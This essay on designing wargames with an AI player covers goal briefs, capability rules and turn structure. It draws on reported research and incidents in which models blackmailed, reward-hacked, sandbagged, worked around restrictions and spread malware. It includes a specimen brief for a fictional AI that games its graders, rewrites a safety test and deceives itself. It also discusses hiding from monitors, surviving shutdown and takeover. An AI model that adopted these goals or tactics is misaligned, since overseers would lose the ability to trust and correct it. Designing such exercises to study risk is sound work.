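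Team members playing the AI have to agree on what it wants, and if they tell different lies to different people, the other players may catch them for reasons unrelated to the AI's abilities. Three people can manage this if they settle their goals before play. In The Endgame, playtesters disagreed about what the AI was, so adding team members could have added more interpretations. One reader of the playtester's account suggested letting an online audience play the AI together, so that it could do far more at once than the human players. This would also make it much harder to keep the AI's character consistent and its plan secret.

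Secrecy poses different problems in the two games. At a table as small as Adler's, everyone notices when the AI player leaves the room with the facilitator, and a suspicious president may order an investigation. Facilitators can reduce the problem by talking privately with every player in every turn, or by taking all orders in writing. Whispered conversations are much easier to hide in a room of 40 people, but The Endgame's game master had to follow all the teams at once. Even one action per team per round would have meant 39 rulings for 13 teams over three rounds. A secret move by the AI is useful only if the game master remembers it when another team does something that would expose it.

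The smaller format is safer for a first attempt. One facilitator can keep track of a dozen people, and a player who is unsure what the AI is can ask. Organisers could still use a team for the AI, as in The Endgame, by giving the role to two people so that one can plan while the other talks. Both should hear the same statement of what the AI is, who built it and what its goals are before the first turn.

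## Writing the brief: the AI's goals, loyalties and secrets

To play the AI as a character, a player needs to know more than what it is and who built it. When the president threatens a shutdown, the player has a few minutes to decide whether the AI would lie, bargain or comply. A usable brief lets the player decide without asking the umpire.

### Why "you are misaligned" is too little

A player whose brief says "You are the company's newest AI, and you are secretly misaligned" knows only that the AI's goals differ from the ones its developers intended. That description fits both an AI that fakes its test results to get a better score and one that wants to cover the Earth in data centres, but they would make very different opponents. The first would have no reason to steal a missile. The second might, and it would care about its test results only as long as they kept it running.

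A player whose brief leaves gaps will probably fall back on the film villain, a machine that despises people, hides its plan and attacks at the end. That character is easy to play, but the other players learn to look for malice and may overlook a system that only lies about a missed deadline.

Something similar may have happened to language models. Claude models from the AI company Anthropic resorted to blackmail in test scenarios. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced this behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. This finding concerns models rather than human players, but it makes the film villain a less far-fetched forecast. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, includes science-fiction tropes among the possible origins of a powerful AI's goals. Designers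 can therefore assign the villain on purpose, as one possibility among several, but they should avoid getting it by default in every session.

### What the brief has to settle

Kokotajlo wrote his forecast to choose goals for Agent-3, the AI in *AI 2027* that takes over the work of a company's research engineers. Game designers can also pick goals from it. He and two colleagues guessed how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. The table gives his guess first, and the wording for briefs is illustrative.

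| Kind of goal | How a brief might put it | Three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| The written specification | Follow the company's published rules, even if its managers want something else | 25%, 5%, 40% |
| The developers' intentions | Do what your makers meant, even if they wrote something else | 15%, 30%, 40% |
| A distorted version of either | Be honest, but count a misleading statement as honest if it is literally true | 70%, 40%, 50% |
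| High scores | Get the best possible marks from whoever assesses your work | 50%, 5%, 20% |
| Things that went along with high scores in training | Gather information and computing power, whatever the task | 50%, 80%, 50% |
| Something else | Follow the moral theory you have worked out for yourself | 50%, 90%, 50% |

Each column adds up to more than 100% because an AI can have several goals. The guesses date from April 2025 and differ widely, most of all on high scores. But all three forecasters thought it at least 80% likely that the AI would pursue different goals in different circumstances, so a brief that gives the AI a single goal describes an AI that none of them expected.

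Goals that only happened to coincide with success in training are the hardest to imagine. Kokotajlo gives the example of a small neural network trained to find cheese in virtual mazes, where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it and headed for the corner. An AI with a goal like this could seem well behaved in the office and do something bizarre in an emergency.

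If the AI has two goals, the brief must specify which one takes priority. In what Kokotajlo calls a weighted compromise, the AI balances both goals all the time. For example, an AI that weighs high scores against honesty might mislead slightly in every report. In an if-else compromise, the AI pursues one goal under certain conditions and the other the rest of the time. It might pursue high scores in 95% of situations and obey its specification in the 5% where the text is explicit. If-else rules are much easier to play, because the player only has to notice whether the condition holds. Adler's instruction to choose self-preservation over humanity's good if the two conflicted was just as simple to apply.

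The brief should also state what the AI will not do. Kokotajlo separates goals, which are mostly about consequences, from principles such as honesty and promise-keeping, which are about the action itself. If an AI wants power but never lies, the safety chief can ask outright whether it has copied itself, and it has to confess, refuse to answer or change the subject. Limits also protect the session, because without them a player who has run out of ideas may release a plague in turn 2 and leave everyone else with nothing to do.

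The AI could also be wrong about its own values. Training might have stretched its idea of honesty without the AI noticing. Kokotajlo compares this to a company that justifies every profitable decision by its humanitarian mission. A brief for a self-deceived AI can tell the player which excuses to believe. Kokotajlo also suggests that an AI's goals may be stable only in situations like those in its training, and that elsewhere it could act unpredictably but still very competently. If the goals might shift, the umpire can write the new ones on a sealed card and hand it over when a particular event occurs, so that the AI player is as surprised as everybody else.

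The player also needs to know whether the AI regards its successor as a continuation of itself, an ally or a rival with unknown goals. The brief should specify this for copies that are already running, too. A player who thinks of them all as one being will sacrifice a copy more readily than a player who thinks of them as colleagues.

Secrets work best when the brief states them as specific facts that other players can discover. For example, "You altered last month's security log, and a backup is still in the Ohio office" gives the safety chief something to find, which "You are deceptive" does not. The brief should list anything the AI has already done, any ability it has concealed and who else knows. It should also give the AI's capability levels, so that the player knows which lies and break-ins are worth attempting.

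### A fixed goal, a ranked mixture or a draw

A fixed-goal brief gives the AI the same single aim in every session. In *The Treacherous Turn*, for example, expressions of human happiness earn points. The player can learn a fixed goal in a minute, and organisers can more easily compare sessions with different human players. However, knowledge, power and resources help with almost any aim, so a single-minded AI may spend most of the game collecting them, whatever its goal.

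A ranked brief lists several goals and principles in order of importance. An AI might put its own survival first, its specification second and its company's success third. As with Adler's character, conflict arises only when events force the AI to choose between them. The human players can sometimes remove the conflict by credibly promising not to delete the AI, which can then go back to following its specification. That makes a ranked brief a good choice for games about bargaining. It takes longer to learn, though, and a strict order is cruder than the way a real system might balance its goals.

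The AI Futures Project draws the goals at random. One participant in its "Optimal China" session, where the AI sought power within some ethical limits, recalls that the possible results included misaligned goals, aligned goals and combinations of the two. *AI Goals Forecast* shows why odds taken from a sincere forecast may not suit a game. If the umpire rolled separately for each of the six kinds of goal, using Kokotajlo's guesses as the odds, an AI with only specified or intended goals would turn up in about one session out of 74. Experienced players would therefore assume, nearly always correctly, that the AI was misaligned.

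Organisers who want players to be truly unsure whether the AI is aligned have to make aligned AIs more common than they may expect them to be, perhaps one in three, and should tell the players that these odds are not a prediction. Every odd act by the AI then has at least two explanations. Suppose an aligned AI would openly refuse an order in six sessions out of ten, and a misaligned AI, which has more reason to keep its objections quiet, in two out of ten. Over 30 sessions, the 10 aligned AIs would produce 6 refusals and the 20 misaligned ones 4. A refusal therefore raises the chance that the AI is aligned from 33% to 60%, although it looks like disobedience. But a misaligned AI's player can do the same sum and refuse an order to look principled. The more often players do that, the weaker a refusal is as evidence that the AI is aligned.

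An aligned AI is also demanding to play, because it has to earn the trust of people who have good reason to suspect it. The umpire should make every version of the brief about the same length and put a secret in each. Otherwise the other players may guess the result of the draw from how quickly the AI player finishes reading.

### Four sessions from a forum thread

Four anecdotes from an online forum thread show how much the AI's goals and loyalties can shape a game. Each is a few sentences long, told from memory or at second hand, and none quotes the brief. They are useful examples of what can happen in a game, but they can't show how often it happens.

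In one session, all the AIs were misaligned, yet they declined to build far more powerful successors because they didn't think they could control them, the same problem their makers had faced. One contributor to the thread doubted that real AIs would hold back, since each might expect a rival company's AI to go ahead anyway. Training might also favour AIs that believed they could control a successor, because that belief would let them get on with their research. Another contributor replied that more capable AIs would see more clearly whether the danger was real. A third pointed out that a machine slightly cleverer than people might solve the control problem and so have no reason to refuse.

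Designers can settle this argument with one sentence in the brief on whether the AI believes it could control a successor. If they leave it out, the player's own opinion about AI safety may determine whether the game ever reaches superintelligence.

In another story, told secondhand, the AI on the Western side was aligned, but the other players didn't know that. Whenever they tried to draw out its full abilities, it announced that it was sandbagging, which horrified them and convinced them it was hostile. After the game, its player explained that the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition to a world with AGI. The announcement was, if anything, mildly reassuring, because an AI that meant to deceive them would have had good reason to sandbag quietly. The AI could have prevented the alarm by giving its reasons during the game, so a brief for an aligned AI should specify how much the AI explains,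 and to whom.

A participant in an *AI 2027* game remembers an American AI that stopped work on more capable systems after the Trump administration took over its company. It refused to resume until people it trusted were in charge, but because the race with China was continuing, it was willing to sabotage Chinese progress in the meantime. Its loyalty did not transfer to the company's new management. A player briefed only to "be loyal to your developer" would not have known whom to obey after the takeover, so a brief needs to name the people or the office the AI answers to.

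In the remaining session, the AI followed its specification, which included a flourishing future for humanity, but did not trust the company's leadership, again Trump, to share those aims. This account is so similar to the previous one that both may describe the same game, though the participant who gave it thought they were different. The same participant called the exercise unrealistic and noted that it began with an optimistic mix of values. The AI combined loyalty to the specification with short-sighted reward hacking (cheating to get a high score). Even this fairly benign AI could defy its leaders, because obeying a document is different from obeying the people who wrote it. A brief that requires the AI to follow a specification should also state who may change that specification.

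### Goals that real models make plausible

Designers can now base some of the AI's goals on experiments. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied models that try to get high scores from the automated grader that evaluates their work, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Such a model is hard to identify because it behaves exactly like one that shares the developers' aims, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

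The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and a second copy on documents that said the reverse. Each copy then got a programming task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to complete the task.

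The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected its behavior more as training went on. A test that tempted the models to falsify reports gave a similar result. For harmless choices of programming style, the trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the others.

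This controlled study supports a brief that says, "You want whoever scores your work to score it highly." It is weaker evidence about the AI products people use, because developers normally add safety training to those products and the study's tests mostly involved programming. In a game, the grader might be an automated test or a manager who reads only the summary. The AI keeps its promises when it thinks someone is rewarding honesty and breaks them when it thinks only results count. Unlike a film villain, it can be influenced by human players who change what they reward, or what it believes they reward.

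Designers still have to decide what the AI does when nobody is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might want approval for its own sake or use it to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding modification. Their definition covers both, since the behaviour looks the same under supervision. An AI that uses approval to protect another goal has no reason to please its graders once they can no longer affect that goal. One that wants approval for its own sake might try to take over the scoring process.

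A simpler goal comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). The report describes Claude models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked the tip as spam.

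Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company was investigating its own products and did not say how many incidents it found or in what share of runs they occurred. The report is therefore good evidence that models behave this way, but not of how often they do.

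A brief might express persistence as "Finish the task, and if something blocks you, find a way round it." An AI with this goal can cause a crisis without having any ambition. If the company tells it to restore a hospital's network by midnight, it may break into a supplier's computers to do so and then report success.

More serious incidents give designers a reason to add self-deception. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger clues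 that it was real, the model generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight in these cases. The cases support a brief for a reckless AI that believes whatever lets it continue, but not for a patient conspirator. Case studies by Anthropic give some evidence of other loyalties. For example, models went against a user's instructions in order to protect another model or steer a human colleague. Designers can still write a conspirator, since future systems may differ from today's, but they should tell the players after the game that this part of the brief was conjecture.

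### A specimen brief

The following brief is an illustration and does not come from any published exercise. Halden and its company, Lowmere, are invented.

> You are Halden, the AI that does most of Lowmere's research. You care more about getting high marks from the people and programs that score your work than about whether the work is good. If a rule gets in the way of a task, look for a way round it, but obey any rule that names the exact act it forbids. Never physically harm anyone, even for a perfect score. You believe you are honest. If someone shows you that you cheated, find an innocent explanation and believe it. You see your copies as yourself and your successor as a stranger who will take your place. Work on your successor only while someone is scoring that work. Your secret is that last month you rewrote a safety test so that you would pass, and told yourself the test was faulty.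 The safety chief has the old version but has not compared the two. If nobody can score you any longer, open the sealed envelope.

The opening line places Halden inside a company, which the AI team in The Endgame didn't have. It also gives the player something to do in the first turn, before any crisis begins.

Halden's wish for high marks is based on the experiments on o3. Under the next sentence of the brief, the player chooses work that looks good over work that is good when the two conflict, which will be the most common conflict in the game. If the chief executive asks for a security plan by the end of the turn, the player knows to produce something impressive and leave out the weak points.

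The instructions about rules combine Anthropic's "persistence" with a compromise, in which Halden obeys exact rules but finds ways round vague ones. For example, it will get round "Use customer data responsibly" but obey "Do not open the customer database." The human players can therefore control Halden better by writing more exact rules, if they work out that exactness makes the difference.

The ban on physical harm stops the player from ending the game with a massacre. It isn't based on research, and organisers who want to study the worst cases could leave it out.

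Halden's belief in its own honesty comes from the biased reasoning of Claude Mythos 5. This belief lets the player deny wrongdoing with conviction, so the safety chief will not get a confession by asking and has to look for evidence.

The brief's lines on copies and successors are mostly guesswork. They make Halden willing to lose a copy of itself but reluctant to help with its own successor. Lowmere can get Halden to do that work by grading it, but Halden is tempted to fake graded work.

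The rewritten test gives the human players a fair chance of catching Halden, but only if the safety chief's brief mentions the old version without saying why it matters.

Before the game, the umpire shuffles three cards and seals one in the envelope. Depending on the card, Halden will carry on as its specification describes, try to seize the scoring system, or try to prevent anyone from modifying it. The player doesn't know which card is inside, so they can't give it away in the first turn.

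## Setting and limiting what the AI can do

Halden's brief describes what the AI wants and what it is hiding, but gives no capability levels. If the player announces that Halden has read the president's email, the umpire has no basis for deciding whether it could. A game needs a way to set the AI's abilities. It also needs a limit on how often the AI may use them, since even a mediocre hacker will get in somewhere after enough tries.

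Designers set and limit the AI's abilities in four main ways. The scenario can fix them in advance, other players' research can unlock them, the AI's actions can use up a limited stock of resources, or the umpire can veto whatever seems impossible. A game can combine these methods, as the AI Futures Project's exercise does with a fixed schedule and an umpire's rulings.

### A schedule fixed by the scenario

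The designers make a schedule by dividing a forecast into turns and writing down how good the AI is at each kind of task in each turn. Adler's character improved at the pace *AI 2027* predicts, and Adler did not have to earn the improvement. Groups that start from the same schedule face an equally able AI, which makes their sessions easier to compare.

An entry for one turn might read "Hacking: better than any human team. Persuasion: as good as a top lobbyist. Robotics: poor." Separate ratings are useful because one skill may decide the game. A participant in the AI Futures Project's "Optimal China" session concluded that an AI could take over by persuasion early on, when it was very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman, but was unsure whether real AIs would be that persuasive. With separate ratings, organisers can lower the AI's persuasion rating, rerun the game and see whether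 it still wins.

A schedule for the AI's progress stops being realistic when players change the conditions it assumed. In the "Optimal China" session, missile strikes destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. If the AI had kept improving on schedule anyway, the players would have learned that nothing they did could slow it. One fix is to tie the schedule to computing power, so that an AI with half its computers advances half a step per turn. Real research would not slow in such exact proportion, but players can understand the rule and plan around it.

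Anyone who has read the forecast also knows roughly what the AI can do in each turn, whereas officials in a real crisis would not know this. The umpire can restore some doubt by secretly moving the schedule one turn forwards or back.

### Levels that other players unlock

Designers can instead let the AI improve only when someone in the game improves it. Companies and governments put staff and money into research, and each finished project raises the AI's level. Intelligence Rising's technology tree works like this, although the game has no AI player. Teams spend "talent" points on research. A team can win by developing AGI safely, but everyone loses if any team develops it without sufficient safety measures. Designers could add an AI player to such a game by listing the AI's abilities at each level of the tree.

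The human players' decisions then directly affect the AI. If a treaty stops the research, the AI stops improving, and the umpire doesn't have to rewrite a schedule.

If the AI player grows stronger when the human players' research succeeds, the humans may cancel a new model to avoid strengthening an opponent. The head of a real company would see the model as a product and wouldn't have this reason to cancel it. Cancellation would also leave the AI player with little to do. Designers can make it costly, for example by giving the company debts that it can repay only by developing a better model.

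A detailed tree also takes time away from the crisis. CSER reports that later versions of Intelligence Rising made it simpler to develop technology and resolve unusual actions, partly to keep the exercise focused on its main objectives. An AI player would need only a few levels, as long as each one allows something new.

### Resources the AI must spend

Even a superb hacker cannot attack everything at once. To represent this, the umpire can give the AI limited resources and decide how much each action uses. Suppose the AI has ten units of computing power and breaking into a ministry takes six, so it cannot break into two ministries in the same turn. If it uses the remaining four units to hide its tracks, it has none left for the research its company expects, and a manager may notice the delay.

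Money works much like computing power, and the AI can use it to rent more machines or hire people who do not know who is paying them. Access to people is harder to quantify. An AI that answers customers' questions needs an introduction, a job in the ministry or a stolen telephone number before it can talk to the defence minister. But access may not stay scarce. The participant in "Optimal China" thought that, past a certain level of capability, everyone of strategic importance would need AI advisers. From then on, a game that still makes the AI work for each conversation with a minister is limiting it artificially.

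Designers have to guess at prices, and a clever player will look for one that is too low. If a rented server costs one unit and supplies two units in the next turn, an AI that reinvests everything will turn 10 units into 160 in four turns. The designers may want that kind of growth, but they should know about it before the session. Someone also has to keep the accounts, which can be too much for an AI player who is busy negotiating.

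### The Treacherous Turn

The Treacherous Turn, a 2023 game in which the players jointly act as one misaligned AI against humans played by a game master, centers on limits to what the AI can do. Its rulebook is public, and the game's *Downloads* page describes four chapters of rules, revised in August 2023, with instructions for portraying the AI together and advice for the game master on portraying the world around it.

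The AI has several specialised "theories", or areas of competence, and each player typically controls one. According to The Treacherous Turn's *Web Tool*, a page the designers wrote shortly before the release, each specialisation has its own upgrades and insights. The AI therefore improves in particular areas, and the player responsible for an area keeps track of what it can do there.

The theories an AI lacks matter as much as those it has. In the starter scenario, *A Game Called Reality*, the AI has physical, agentic and epistemic theory, names that suggest skill with objects, other agents and knowledge. It has no digital theory, although digital obstacles are prominent. The AI is therefore not the brilliant hacker that some players may expect, and they have to approach a locked computer some other way.

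The AI also starts out with little reach. *AI takeover tabletop RPG*, a call for playtesters, begins its scenario in a stage called "Confinement", where the AI is a game-playing system in a nursing home. It has observed what looks like a vast game world outside but cannot get there, so it must first find and access the internet. Without digital theory, the players might try to get a nurse to connect a cable for them. This plan depends on the AI's access to people, and the game master decides how the nurse reacts.

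For longer stretches of game time, the rules have a "long mode", in which the AI spends compute points on computational actions. A shared online tracker records points spent, actions completed and turns passed, and has templates for the most common actions. The players also keep an event log, where they write down plans as they think of them, along with any rules that apply, and mark each plan green once the AI has carried it out. The designers present the log as a memory aid, but it also makes it harder for a player to claim during a crisis that the AI took some convenient precaution a month ago.

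*The Treacherous Turn is finished* also lists automatic tracking of time and background events for the game master, as well as support for arithmetic and dice rolls. All this suits a group that spends the whole session on the AI. The playtests lasted three to four hours, with a follow-up a week later. A lone AI player in a crisis game has perhaps half an hour per turn and nobody to share the bookkeeping with, so organisers who borrow the system should simplify it, for instance to three skills and one pool of compute points.

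They should also be careful in interpreting an AI's success in *A Game Called Reality*. The designers made progress easy and setbacks "informative rather than punishing", and they reward players who attempt outlandish plans. The game master controls every human obstacle and wants the players to enjoy themselves. Separate players in the roles of president, safety chief and foreign minister would be much less accommodating.

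### The umpire's veto

The umpire's veto takes no preparation. The umpire allows each attempted move, refuses it or sets its odds of success. The Endgame relied mainly on this method. The veto covers moves the designers didn't anticipate, and it lets the umpire stop a desperate AI player from inventing a mind-control signal in the last turn.

An umpire can only judge a plan by what people already know, but if the AI is supposed to be better than every human expert, some of its successful plans should look impossible to experts. Refusing all such plans reduces the AI to human level, but the player could claim anything if the umpire accepted them all. A workable compromise is to allow any action within the AI's capability level unless it contradicts something already established in the game. For example, the AI cannot hack into a computer that the safety chief unplugged in the previous turn,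 however skilled it is.

Vetoes also take time. One person who had played both the AI Futures Project's exercise and a shorter game in a similar format wanted accurate responses to players' creative strategies, but felt that in both games the game master had time only for quick, improvised rulings.

Contrary Research uses a language model to judge its game, which is set in a world based on *AI 2027* and has five teams, none of which plays an AI. Each team has two minutes to submit its secret actions, then the model processes them all together and narrates the results. A language model can read fifteen orders faster than a person can. According to the rules, the game has "no dice" and "no luck", but players still have to guess what the model will accept. If someone played an AI in such a game, the model's opinion of what AI can do would determine that player's powers.

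### A redesign of The Endgame

In *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, the game designer who playtested The Endgame proposes a second version in which resources limit what teams can do and the AI grows stronger as companies build better models. This version is a set of ideas for a future playtest, so nobody yet knows how well it works.

The five resources are chip fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. A company needs a little computing power to keep its existing models running and a great deal to train a new one. Fabrication is the bottleneck for the whole game. It is slow to acquire and devastating to lose. An attack on chip factories would therefore limit every company's future models under the ordinary rules, and no one would need to make a special ruling on how much it slows the AI.

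The players on the AI team mostly watch at first, because the designer thinks it unrealistic for an autonomous superintelligence to be running already in early 2027. Each new model earns its company capital but may turn out to be dangerous or misaligned. One model might find 400 unknown flaws in a security company's software, and another might try to wipe out humanity. As better models come into use, the AI team gains powers that could include launching cyberattacks, persuading people, and taking control of money, computers and eventually military units.

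These gains build on one another. By about "Tier 6", the AI is nearly unstoppable unless the whole world puts everything else aside to fight it, and even that may come too late. The AI's current capabilities are hidden from the other teams, who have to work out how capable it has become.

That secrecy could easily fail. If every new model raises the AI by one tier, the other teams only have to count the models. The umpire could instead roll a die in secret for each model and make that model misaligned on a 1. After five models, there would be a 60% chance that at least one was misaligned, and the companies would have to investigate to find out which. The die could also decide whether a model raises the AI's tier.

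In a game as short as The Endgame, an AI team that only watches the first round misses a third of the play. It could instead spend that round playing the part of the companies' current models, which can answer questions and give advice but have no power to act. The other players would get used to consulting the AI, which would help the AI team later.

The designer also wants research to bring diminishing returns. If each model earns less than the one before while the danger grows, a company with no competitors would eventually stop, but one with competitors might continue for fear of losing its customers. This represents a race well, but if the payments are too low, everyone stops at Tier 3 and the AI team never gets to use most of its powers.

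### Realism against a fair chance

The designer argues that a game in which humanity and the AI are evenly matched from the first turn would be boring and a poor analogy for reality. In the designer's view, a misaligned superintelligence is frightening because it is likely to take people by surprise. If that is right, players of a game that keeps both sides evenly matched will learn to expect a warning and a fair fight.

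Human players who face a Tier 6 AI in the last round have almost nothing left to decide. They may conclude that nobody could have stopped it, even though a designer chose the tier at which it became unstoppable. The faster the AI grows, the more the ending depends on that choice.

The Treacherous Turn largely avoids this conflict because its players are on the AI's side and enjoy becoming more powerful. In the comments on its announcement, Kokotajlo wrote that the game was "approximately 100% optimized to be fun", since it would not be useful otherwise, and that he thought the realism made it more fun. In The Endgame, most players are on human teams, so if the AI grew in power the same way, almost everyone would spend much of the game losing.

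The redesign's winning conditions may give the human players something to compete for even as the AI pulls ahead. The designer considers giving each team its own specific, probably public, conditions for victory, with everyone else losing if the AI achieves its own. A government could then try to beat its rivals while making sure that none of them let the AI win. In a game about whether the AI is misaligned, the AI's conditions should stay secret, because publishing them would give away its goals. The designer's alternative is to have no winning conditions, which felt more scientific but less satisfying to play.

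Two sessions of the AI Futures Project's exercise suggest that a steep rise in AI capability need not decide the result. The "Optimal China" participant had previously played a version in which an unusually worried and competent US government led an international pause in AI development, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government had similar worries but much less computing power and influence to bargain with, and the AIs won easily. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, though the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. These are one person's memories, but in both sessions the outcome seems to have depended on whether the humans could stop the AI's progress early.

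Designers can give the humans a fair chance before the AI becomes unstoppable, then let it be as strong as they think realistic. At each capability tier below that point, the AI should leave some evidence the humans could find, and at least one human action should be able to slow it down. Once the humans can no longer slow it down, the umpire should end the game and use the remaining time to ask the players when they could last have changed the result.

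### A worked example with two dice

This example uses invented numbers. Halden wants a minister to back a new data centre, and the umpire rolls two dice to see whether it succeeds. At a low level of persuasion, Halden needs 10 or more. Six of the 36 possible rolls are that high, so its chance is 17%. At a higher level, it needs only 7 or more, which 21 rolls achieve, so its chance is 58%.

Suppose Halden can try three times in a turn, with an email, a briefing paper and a call from a friendly lobbyist. If the attempts are independent, a low-level Halden has a 58% chance of failing all three (30/36 × 30/36 × 30/36), and so a 42% chance of at least one success. At the higher level, the chance of at least one success is 93%.

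| Attempts in one turn | Low level (10 or more) | Higher level (7 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 17% | 58% |
| Three, independent | 42% | 93% |
| Three, with the target rising by one after each failure | 26% | 82% |

The low-level Halden would have a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, slightly better than the more persuasive Halden's chance with one. Three attempts in each of four turns would raise the low-level Halden's chance to 89%. Setting a low capability level therefore does little to limit the AI unless the umpire also limits how often the player can roll.

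Repeated attempts to persuade the same minister are unlikely to be independent, because someone who has just refused will be more suspicious the next time. The last row of the table therefore makes each new attempt harder. The umpire can also require a new argument for each attempt, or have the minister report a failed one to the president, so that the player must weigh the risk of trying again.

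A simpler limit is a fixed number of actions. Contrary Research allows each of its teams one to three per round. The same cap for an AI would be easy to enforce, but it would treat a system that can hold thousands of conversations at once like a single government. Designers could raise the cap as the AI improves, but they should first calculate how that changes the odds. If the higher level allows three independent attempts instead of one, Halden's chance of winning over the minister rises from 17% to 93%. With one attempt at both levels, it rises to 58%, which leaves the other players a reasonable chance to react.

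## What the AI player sees and does in a turn

Halden can attempt only a limited number of actions each turn. Its player also needs to know what Halden has noticed since the last turn, who will talk to it, and which of its actions the other players will hear about.

The turn sequence in Contrary Research's rule sheet would also suit a game with an AI role. First, a screen shows everybody the new state of the world. The teams then make proposals to the whole room, followed by private deals that may contradict what they said publicly. Finally, each team submits its actions in secret, and the game master resolves them all together. The table below adapts this sequence to a half-hour turn, with illustrative timings.

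| Stage | Minutes | The AI player | The other players |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 3 | Hears the public news | Hear the same news |
| Private reports | 2 | Reads a note on what the AI has picked up through its work | Read notes of their own |
| Talk | 15 | Answers anyone who consults the AI, and approaches people it can reach | Negotiate, and consult the AI |
| Orders | 5 | Writes down public announcements and secret actions | Do the same |
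| Results | 5 | Learns what the AI could find out | Learn what their characters would notice |

Suppose the news is that the United States and China will discuss inspecting each other's data centres. Halden's player then reads in a private note that the safety chief has asked an engineer to compare two versions of a safety test, one of which Halden secretly rewrote. Halden knows about the request because it manages the engineers' work queue.

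During the talk, the chief executive wants to know what inspections would cost Lowmere. Halden's player gives an accurate estimate of the costs and leaves out the benefits. The president doesn't use Halden, but the president's security adviser does, so the player offers the adviser the same estimate. The Chinese foreign minister refuses to speak to the AI.

The player then writes a public order to release the estimate under the company's name and a secret order to put the engineer's comparison behind some work on a new product. Halden already runs the queue, so the umpire allows this without a roll. Everyone hears about the estimate on the news. The safety chief hears only that the comparison will take another week, and can either accept the delay or ask who changed the queue.

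The umpire has told the safety chief the effect of the secret order, but not that the order caused it. Without any announcement, even careful humans could not catch Halden, but if the umpire also announced the cause, no secret would last beyond the turn. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in which the AI survived a worldwide shutdown by hiding on a few computers. The players did not play out what followed, but when the game ended they assessed their position and largely agreed that the AI would outmanoeuvre everyone. Hidden survival is a realistic danger, but that result was decided by the players' opinion of what a superintelligence could do.

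### How much the AI should notice

An AI that writes a company's software and guards its network could plausibly read most of what the staff write to one another. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a committee at the AI company locks the shared memory of an AI called Agent-4, which does nothing to prevent it. One reader objected that Agent-4 worked on the company's cybersecurity, so it could have seen people discussing its misalignment and prepared.

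One of the scenario's authors replied that the committee might have met out of Agent-4's sight and acted before it could respond. The reader doubted that anyone could plan, write and test such a lock without the system in charge of security noticing. The author called this the best objection the team had received so far. The preparations the reader had in mind had never come up in the team's wargames, which the author thought might be because the players lacked imagination. Another possible reason is that the AI players didn't know what they were allowed to read, since a player who doesn't know that the AI can see the security team's messages is unlikely to act on them.

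A player at a shared table may instead know more than the AI would. Adler sat across from the president and the chief of staff. If those two had discussed a shutdown in their seats, he would have heard it, even if their characters were in a sealed room with their phones outside. An AI player who reacts to such a conversation makes the AI look better informed than it is, and the humans may conclude that secrecy is useless.

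Gamers call this metagaming, or using knowledge that the player has but the character lacks. According to *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, Phoenix trusted the players of The Endgame not to do it. But an honest AI player can't forget an overheard plan, and may avoid a sensible precaution for fear of seeming to cheat. The umpire can help by requiring the player to cite the note, message or conversation that prompted each secret order, and rejecting the order if the player can't. For example, the umpire would accept "Move the backups because the chief executive asked me about shutdown procedures."

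Separate rooms prevent most overhearing. The Davis Center's *Race Against AI Inside Red Horizon* describes a 2018 exercise in which teams representing the United States, China, Russia and NATO each received a confidential briefing. An incident involving AI brought the American team close to starting a nuclear war. The other three teams heard nothing of this until the final debrief and thought they had spent the afternoon in lively negotiations. But Red Horizon can have up to 70 participants and needs dozens of specialists to run.

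In a game for a dozen people, the AI player alone can sit in another room with a laptop while everyone else consults the AI by text message. This is close to how people use AI systems, and it leaves a transcript for the debrief. The player can't see who looks nervous, which is realistic for an AI without a camera. The main drawback is that the player sits alone with nothing to do if nobody sends a message for ten minutes. The organisers should therefore give at least two human characters a reason to consult the AI in the first turn.

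Written notes take less work. Before the game, the umpire lists the channels the AI can read, for example Lowmere's email and work queue but not the safety chief's paper notebook or conversations in the car park. Players write down anything sensitive they want to exchange and mark the channel. The umpire gives the AI player a copy of every note sent through a listed channel. The human players can then choose what to keep secret, but secrecy should limit what else they can do. If a meeting in the car park can include only two people, the safety chief can hide a plan from Halden but can't also consult the board and the engineers that turn.

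The list should change with events. In the "Optimal China" session, the public had no access to the most advanced model at one stage, but had access to frontier systems at another. A public release gives the AI player many more people to talk to and learn from, while taking the system off the company's network removes some.

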